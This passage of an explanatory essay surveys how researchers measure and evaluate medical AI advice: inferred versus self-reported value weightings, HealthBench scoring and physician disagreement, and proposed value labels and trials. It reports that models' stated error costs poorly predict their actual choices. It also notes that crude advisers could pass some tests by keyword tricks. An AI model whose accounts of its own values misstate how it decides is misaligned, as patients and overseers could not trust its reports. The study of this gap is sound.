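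The two answers together show how heavily the model weighs each kind of error. This reverses the calculation in the earlier biopsy example, which used the harm of a missed cancer to set the threshold for acting. If a model diagnoses diabetes at a probability of 20%, it must be treating a missed illness as more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm. If its answer is "no diabetes" at 10%, it must be treating a missed illness as less than 9 times as bad. If it defers at 50%, it must be treating deferral as less than half as bad as a false alarm.

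Real choices aren't this tidy, so the researchers fitted the costs statistically and allowed for some randomness. They also asked the models directly what the costs should be. They then checked how often each set of costs, combined with the model's own probabilities, predicted its actual decisions:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
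| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions that the costs were then used to predict. The question about costs was also ambiguous, since it asked what the costs should be, not which ones the model used. A doctor might sincerely say that a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy and still not order biopsies as often as that ratio implies. Either way, a developer who wants to know a model's default values shouldn't rely on asking it.

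The researchers then told the models how bad to consider each type of error and inferred the models' weightings again from their new decisions. They measured movement in doublings, so if a model had treated a missed illness as twice as bad as a false alarm and was told to treat it as eight times as bad, a result of four counted as halfway. The inferred weightings usually moved toward the target, but often fell short or went past it. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target more often than the other models, but it still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings, compared with 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 moved the wrong way most often, and Llama was the most likely to overshoot.

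Including a probability in the prompt also changed the models' apparent values. Some models that had deferred almost every decision became more willing to diagnose, as if deferring now counted as a worse outcome. An adviser helping a patient choose between A and B should be able to update the chance that A works without changing how bad it rates the side effects.

### Newer models

In July 2026, an overlapping team tested later models on emergencies in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026). They started from an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, sent only 48% of patients with clear emergencies to hospital, along with about 10% of those who didn't need to go. They wanted to know whether the service had failed to recognise the emergencies or had set too high a threshold for sending patients to hospital.

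The researchers could no longer test the service, so they tested GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran it. The model's probability estimates separated emergencies from other cases well. When told that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without raising more false alarms. Much of the problem therefore seems to have been an unstated value judgment, although the service did somewhat worse than that alone would predict.

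The team then gave 18 configurations of six models 1,248 versions of the cases. The instructions ranged from treating a missed emergency as 100 times as bad as a false alarm to treating it as one hundredth as bad. GPT-5.4 followed these instructions closely even with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek V4 did so across most of the range with reasoning on. The instructions barely affected the answers of GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek V4 without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but by less than instructed, especially at the extremes.

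So stronger models can follow an explicit trade-off much better than the earlier diagnosis study suggested. These models still had different defaults, and a model's default could change with its reasoning setting.

However, these tests gave the models patients' values as numbers, and patients rarely express their values that way. It is also unclear whether Claude's restraint was a fault. A person who says that an unnecessary trip to hospital is 100 times as bad as a missed heart attack may have misunderstood the question, and an adviser might do better to ask again than to act on that answer.

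### Is a consistent default a fault?

Consistency is usually a good quality in an adviser. A doctor who recommended different treatments to two patients with the same illness and values would seem careless.

A physician with strong views advises a few thousand people, but one model may advise millions. *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, an earlier version of the VALUEPRISM study, calls this a "deployment monoculture". The 12 models' inferred values differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did, but a patient usually talks to only one model.

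A variety of doctors doesn't necessarily serve patients better, though. Suppose 1,000 patients face a decision on which physicians split 72% to 28%, and 600 of the patients would be better off, by their own values, with the option most physicians favour. If each patient sees a random physician who ignores her values, 544 patients (72% of 600 plus 28% of 400) get the recommendation that suits them. If they all use the same model instead, 600 do when it always recommends the option most physicians favour, and 400 do when it always recommends the other.

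Because physicians differ, patients who get the wrong advice can seek a second opinion or find a doctor who thinks as they do, whereas asking the same model again will almost always produce the same answer. Chandak and colleagues suggest that patients could hear from several models, but someone would have to choose the models and decide how to combine their advice. Pairs of the 12 models agreed on 60% to 92% of the cases, compared with 38% to 82% for pairs of physicians, so a second model may add less than a second doctor would.

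A shared default would also be harder to notice. Regional differences in prostate surgery rates revealed the urologists' influence, but if every region had followed the same model, the rates might have looked similar and raised no concern.

### How much should a stated value change the advice?

A strong default does less harm if the patient can override it by saying what she wants. But how much the advice should change depends on what the model would have recommended anyway. Suppose a patient says that quality of life matters more to her than length of life. If the model's default already favors quality of life, its advice probably suits her and shouldn't change. If the default favors length of life, her statement may be reason enough to switch. If she has an infection that a week of antibiotics would cure, her statement shouldn't affect the advice at all.

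The size of the change is therefore a poor measure of whether a model follows its patients. On Basu's index, a model earns no credit when its default already fits the patient, and full credit when it overreacts. DeepSeek-R1's drop to the most conservative score may have been an overreaction, since a patient who wants fewer side effects hasn't asked for as little treatment as possible. VALUEPRISM can't show how much a model should change its answer either, because it uses cases in which both options are defensible and no answer counts as correct.

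The two studies that told models how to weigh different errors come closest to a standard for judging the models' answers. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model should send a patient to hospital whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1 in 11, and researchers can check whether it does. But the researchers chose those weights, which applied to errors in diagnosis and triage, not to the value of years lived with side effects.

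A comparable test for A and B would need an equally precise statement from the patient. The adviser could ask whether four years with A's side effects would be worth more or less to her than two and a quarter years in full health. If she says more, A is better for her by her own weights, and if she says less, B is. None of these studies asked a patient such a question, so they cannot show whether a model changed its advice too little or too much for the person it was advising.

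## How can advice be evaluated without an agreed answer?

Without knowing what a patient values, an evaluator can check most of what an adviser tells her, but not whether the treatment it recommends is the right one for her. Whichever treatment it recommends, the adviser should state the chances and side effects accurately, mention every reasonable option and make no false claims.

### Scoring the facts separately

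An evaluator could start by separating the statements that evidence can settle from those that depend on the patient:

| Statement | How to score it |
|---|---|
| "A works for 80 patients in 100" | Compare it with the trial results |
| "A's side effects usually fade" | False, because they are constant |
| "A and B are your only options" | False if comfort care alone is also reasonable |
| "Most people can't stand life on A" | Check how many patients stopped taking A |
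| "A is the better treatment" | No factual score, because it depends on her values |

The Brier score grades stated probabilities once the outcomes are known. It is the average squared difference between the probability and what happened, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. If treatment A works for 80% of patients, an AI that always says 80% scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. One that always says 95% scores 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.18. The exaggeration worsens the score by the same amount however much a patient minds the side effects.

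The criteria for false claims have to be specific. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a paper on false medical statements that rubrics overlook, used 12 generic criteria as a baseline, including one that the response must be medically accurate. A grader who didn't know that A's side effects are permanent could mark an answer as accurate even if it said they fade. Deciding which facts an answer must include also takes some judgment about what matters to patients. The legal test of material risk from the Montgomery case is a starting point.

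### How HealthBench handles disagreement

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known attempt to score open-ended health advice. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Language models generated many of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make models fail. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the points available.

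This scoring lets an answer make up for a false claim with points earned elsewhere. Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for stating how long patients live on A and B, 7 for describing A's side effects and 5 for asking what matters to the patient, and deducts 9 for falsely saying that the side effects fade. An answer that does all four scores 11 / 20 = 55%. A short, accurate answer that covers only length of life scores 8 / 20 = 40%. For medical advice, it would be safer to fail any answer that makes a serious false claim and score only the other answers.

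Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. A consensus criterion applies to a conversation only if most of the physicians who reviewed it agreed that it belonged there. To check the automated grader, OpenAI had physicians mark answers against these 34 criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the 60,896 marks and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. The 77.5% agreement on the rest is weaker than it sounds, because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two of them marking at random at that rate would have agreed on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²).

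The HealthBench paper puts agreement between physicians lower, at 55% to 75%. This lower range probably comes from a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, on which physicians scored 0.57 to 0.73 when compared with one another, depending on the theme. All these figures cover only the shared criteria. A physician's preference for A would more likely appear in a criterion written for one conversation, where agreement may be lower.

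In 94% of cases only two physicians marked the answer, so most disagreements between physicians were ties. Because OpenAI compared the automated grader with each physician separately, any verdict the grader gave on a tie matched one physician and contradicted the other. When GPT-4.1 later scores a new model, it gives one verdict per criterion, and the final score does not show where physicians disagreed.

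Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for causes of disagreement among physicians. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% where neither problem applied. A patient's unstated values are a kind of missing information, so telling graders what she wants might reduce their disagreement about A and B. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and they were not designed to capture conflicts between values.

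### Newer benchmarks

HealthBench no longer separates the leading models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that audits medical benchmarks, excluded it in November because eight very different models scored too close together. The project kept HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's harder successor to HealthBench, which has 525 cases based on questions from clinicians. When OpenAI launched the successor earlier in the year, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

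*InclusionMed* breaks down the scores of newer models by type of task:

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78.5 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4 | 57.5 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 |

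The ten highest-ranked models all scored higher on communicating with patients than on making clinical decisions, though few of the tasks tested communication. A model can therefore sound like a good adviser even if its clinical decisions are poor. None of these scores measures how well a model advises patients, because the project found no suitable benchmark for that among 388 candidates.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, shows how much rubric scores depend on covering many points. It has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. When physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, other physicians judged that the answers met an average of only 10.19 criteria. The benchmark therefore gives no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10. An AI could meet 20 of the 30 without asking the patient what she wants, so a developer who cares about that question has to report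 separately whether the AI asked it.

### Tests that need no agreed option

Evaluators can also test how advice responds to a patient's values without deciding whether A or B is better in general.

**Paired patients.** The evaluator gives the AI two patients with the same illness and options. One would accept A's side effects for the extra time and the other would not, so the AI should recommend A to the first and B to the second. Basu tested four models on pairs of this kind, and their advice changed in the right direction for 63% to 100% of the statements that should have changed it. But an AI could pass by recommending B whenever it reads the words "quality of life". Evaluators can detect this with a control pair, in which the patients differ but should both be advised to choose A. For example, if one patient gives life on A a weight of 0.65 and the other gives it 0.9, A yields 2.6 and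 3.6 QALYs, both more than B's 2.25.

Treatment A becomes the better choice for a patient when her weight for life on A passes 0.5625, the break-even point. The evaluator can give the AI cases with weights of 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 and so on, and record where its advice changes from B to A. If the AI doesn't recommend A until the weight reaches 0.70, it gives the wrong advice to patients with weights between 0.5625 and 0.70. A patient with a weight of 0.65 who follows that advice loses 0.35 QALYs. For a patient very close to the break-even point, the best answer is that the treatments are about equally good.

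The evaluator should then change the facts, in case the AI has memorized the break-even weight instead of learning to compare the options. If A gives only three years, the break-even weight rises to 2.25 / 3 = 0.75, so a patient with a weight of 0.6 should now choose B. Even an AI that gets every calculation right can fail a patient whose wishes don't fit the formula. For example, a woman who gives life on A a weight of 0.5 but wants above all to attend a graduation in three years may well be better off with A. The test needs some patients like her.

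One test is to change details that shouldn't affect the recommendation, such as the patient's name or the order in which she mentions her symptoms, and check whether it stays the same. The evaluator also has to rerun the original text, as Chandak and colleagues did, because models sometimes give different answers to the same text. An AI that recommends the same option to everyone would pass this test. Someone also has to decide which details are irrelevant. Age, for example, may change how long a treatment is likely to help, but the AI shouldn't use it as a substitute for the patient's values.

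If the patient has not said what matters to her, the AI should ask before it recommends A or B. But an AI can pass a test of this by asking everyone, including someone with an infection that a week of antibiotics would cure, or by asking and then ignoring the answer. The test should therefore include patients who have already stated their values and patients whose values make no difference. Chandak and colleagues' cases are unsuitable because they state the patient's or family's wishes and make it hard to put off the decision. When physicians graded HealthBench responses, they disagreed most often on criteria about seeking more context (30.0%), so graders may need precise instructions about when a question is necessary.

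Crude advisers can pass some of these tests, which is why evaluators need to run them together:

| Adviser | Paired patients | Break-even | Irrelevant details | Unknown values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends A | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Recommends B on reading "quality of life" | Passes | Fails | Passes unless the wording changes | Fails |
| Always asks, then recommends A | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

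### Values In the Model labels

Test results are useful to patients and hospitals only if they can see them. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) proposes a "Values In the Model" label for medical AI. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* credits Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, with leading the work.

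For one part of the label, the developer would disclose any viewpoint built into the system, such as training to recommend more procedures for a hospital that earns money from each one. The other part would come from tests on cases where values conflict. In one of the proposal's examples, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements. Asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% of clinicians put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. Fourteen language models were also divided. The label would show, for example, whether a system tends toward aggressive or conservative treatment and whether its choices are closer to those of patients, clinicians or insurers.

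*The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to collect the human decisions needed for such comparisons. A large part of it, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record what professionals and members of the public decide and what they think people should decide. A doctor might say that she usually recommends option A but thinks doctors should leave the choice to the patient. If most doctors chose option A and most patients chose option B, the data would show the disagreement but not which group an AI should follow.

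It is not clear who would do the testing. Basu reports the proposal's conclusion that no existing organization has all the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. The HMS Center for Bioethics at Harvard lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Abridge, a medical AI company, among the supporters of the 2025 conference that worked on a framework for these tests. Companies that sell AI to hospitals would benefit from favorable labels, so the testers would need independent funding.

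Labels could also go out of date quickly. Chandak and colleagues describe the value profiles they measured as specific to each model version, so an updated model would need a new label. Published test cases may end up in training data. Testers would then have to replace them, which would make old and new labels harder to compare.

A single label may not suit every specialty. GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its own advice 4 out of 5 in Basu's heart case and 3 in the cancer case. With only one case per specialty, the difference may come from the patients, but it is a good reason to test each specialty separately.

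The most serious objection is that a label such as "tends toward conservative treatment" wouldn't help a patient choose between A and B. A more useful label would state the trade-off. To measure it, testers could describe a patient who has expressed no values, keep B at 2.25 QALYs, and vary how long she would live on A. If the AI starts recommending A at 3.2 years, it is giving each year on A a weight of about 2.25 / 3.2 = 0.70. The label could then say that, unless told otherwise, the adviser assumes four years on A are worth about 2.8 healthy years. A patient who disagreed would know what to correct, though she would gain more from an adviser that asked her. The labels would probably be most useful to hospitals deciding which system to buy.

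### Who should judge the advice

Most developers turn to physicians to evaluate advice. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that physicians help define a good answer and that the company turns their feedback into rubrics. In one comparison, a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other physicians. Physicians are well placed to catch medical errors, but letting them judge whether A is worth its side effects would repeat what happened with the urologists. Physicians may also disagree with each other. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that clinicians can judge records of the same consultation differently because of their specialty's norms and their tolerance for risk.

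Patients taking treatment A know what life on it is like, but a panel of them would leave out those who died or stopped taking it. The public has a claim to judge what a health service should fund, but most people would have to imagine the side effects.

A language model can grade far more answers than any of these groups. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated OpenAI's check of GPT-4.1 on 3,000 physician-graded answers and got an agreement score of 0.707, almost the same as the original 0.709. The grader's results are therefore reproducible, but it may still give higher scores to answers that share its default values. HealthBench Professional, which is OpenAI's benchmark, also uses an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, to grade OpenAI's products and their competitors. GPT-6 Astra's lead may be genuine, and using a grader from another company would be an easy way to check.

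A panel of models would reduce the influence of any one of them. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which a jury of models had a reliability score of 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians, but they think this probably reflects the models' consistency rather than better judgment. Voting can exaggerate a panel's leaning. If three of five models always favour longer life, a majority vote will too, whatever the other two favour. The choice of models therefore determines the panel's leaning, but reporting the split would at least show that the models disagree.

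Different groups can judge different parts of the advice. Physicians can check the medical facts, and people who have taken A, including those who stopped, can say whether the AI describes it fairly. The patient who receives the advice should judge whether it fits. Models can do routine grading as long as people regularly check samples of their work.

### A trial of the four definitions

A trial could test the four definitions of success on real decisions. Researchers would train four copies of the same model on the same medical information and change only the reward. The first copy would maximize QALYs, using the public's weights. The second would maximize the quality of life that patients are predicted to report later, based on earlier patients' questionnaires. The third would fit its advice to each patient's own weights, and the fourth would be rewarded for following the steps of shared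 decision-making. Four groups of patients would each use one copy, and a fifth would use a standard decision aid.

The participants would be adults facing a real choice between longer life and better health, with both treatments available and doctors willing to support either. Many patients would probably take part, judging by the Dutch men who chose their own radiation dose. Each AI would first have to pass the factual tests. Before deciding, patients would learn what standard their adviser uses and discuss the choice with a doctor.

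The researchers should also run all four AIs on past cases before enrolling anyone, to see how often they disagree. If the AIs disagree about only 30% of patients, a 10-point difference between whole groups would require a 33-point difference among those patients. The researchers would do better to study conditions where the AIs often disagree.

Before each patient receives any advice, an interviewer would ask her how many healthy years would be as good to her as her expected time on the longer treatment. The interviewer would word the question both as years gained and as years lost, then ask again a few days later to see how stable her answers are. After the decision, someone who doesn't know which adviser she had would record her choice, test her knowledge, ask how involved she felt and repeat the healthy-years questions. Follow-up at six and twelve months would cover symptoms, physical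 function, regret and whether she had stayed on the treatment. The researchers would have to track deaths for at least four years, since A's survival advantage may not appear until B's patients begin to die.

One main outcome could be the share of patients whose choice matches the weight they gave before the advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% with the decision aid to 70% with any of the four AIs, after allowing for four comparisons, the trial would need about 500 patients per group, or 2,500 in total. Because this outcome favours the third definition, the researchers should also agree in advance on what would count against each one:

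| Definition | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| QALYs | Patients gain QALYs by the public's weights but lose them by their own |
| Patients' reports | Scores rise but measured function does not, or the group's lead depends on the score given to death |
| Patients' own values | Many answers cross the break-even point before any advice, or move further after it than in the decision-aid group although both groups know the same facts |
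| Shared decision-making | Patients feel more involved, but their choices fit their earlier answers no better than with the decision aid, and they regret them as often |

Each AI might do best on the measure it was trained for. The trial could then show how much patients lose on the other measures, such as how many more of them get a treatment they would have turned down by their own weights. People would still have to decide which of those losses matters most.
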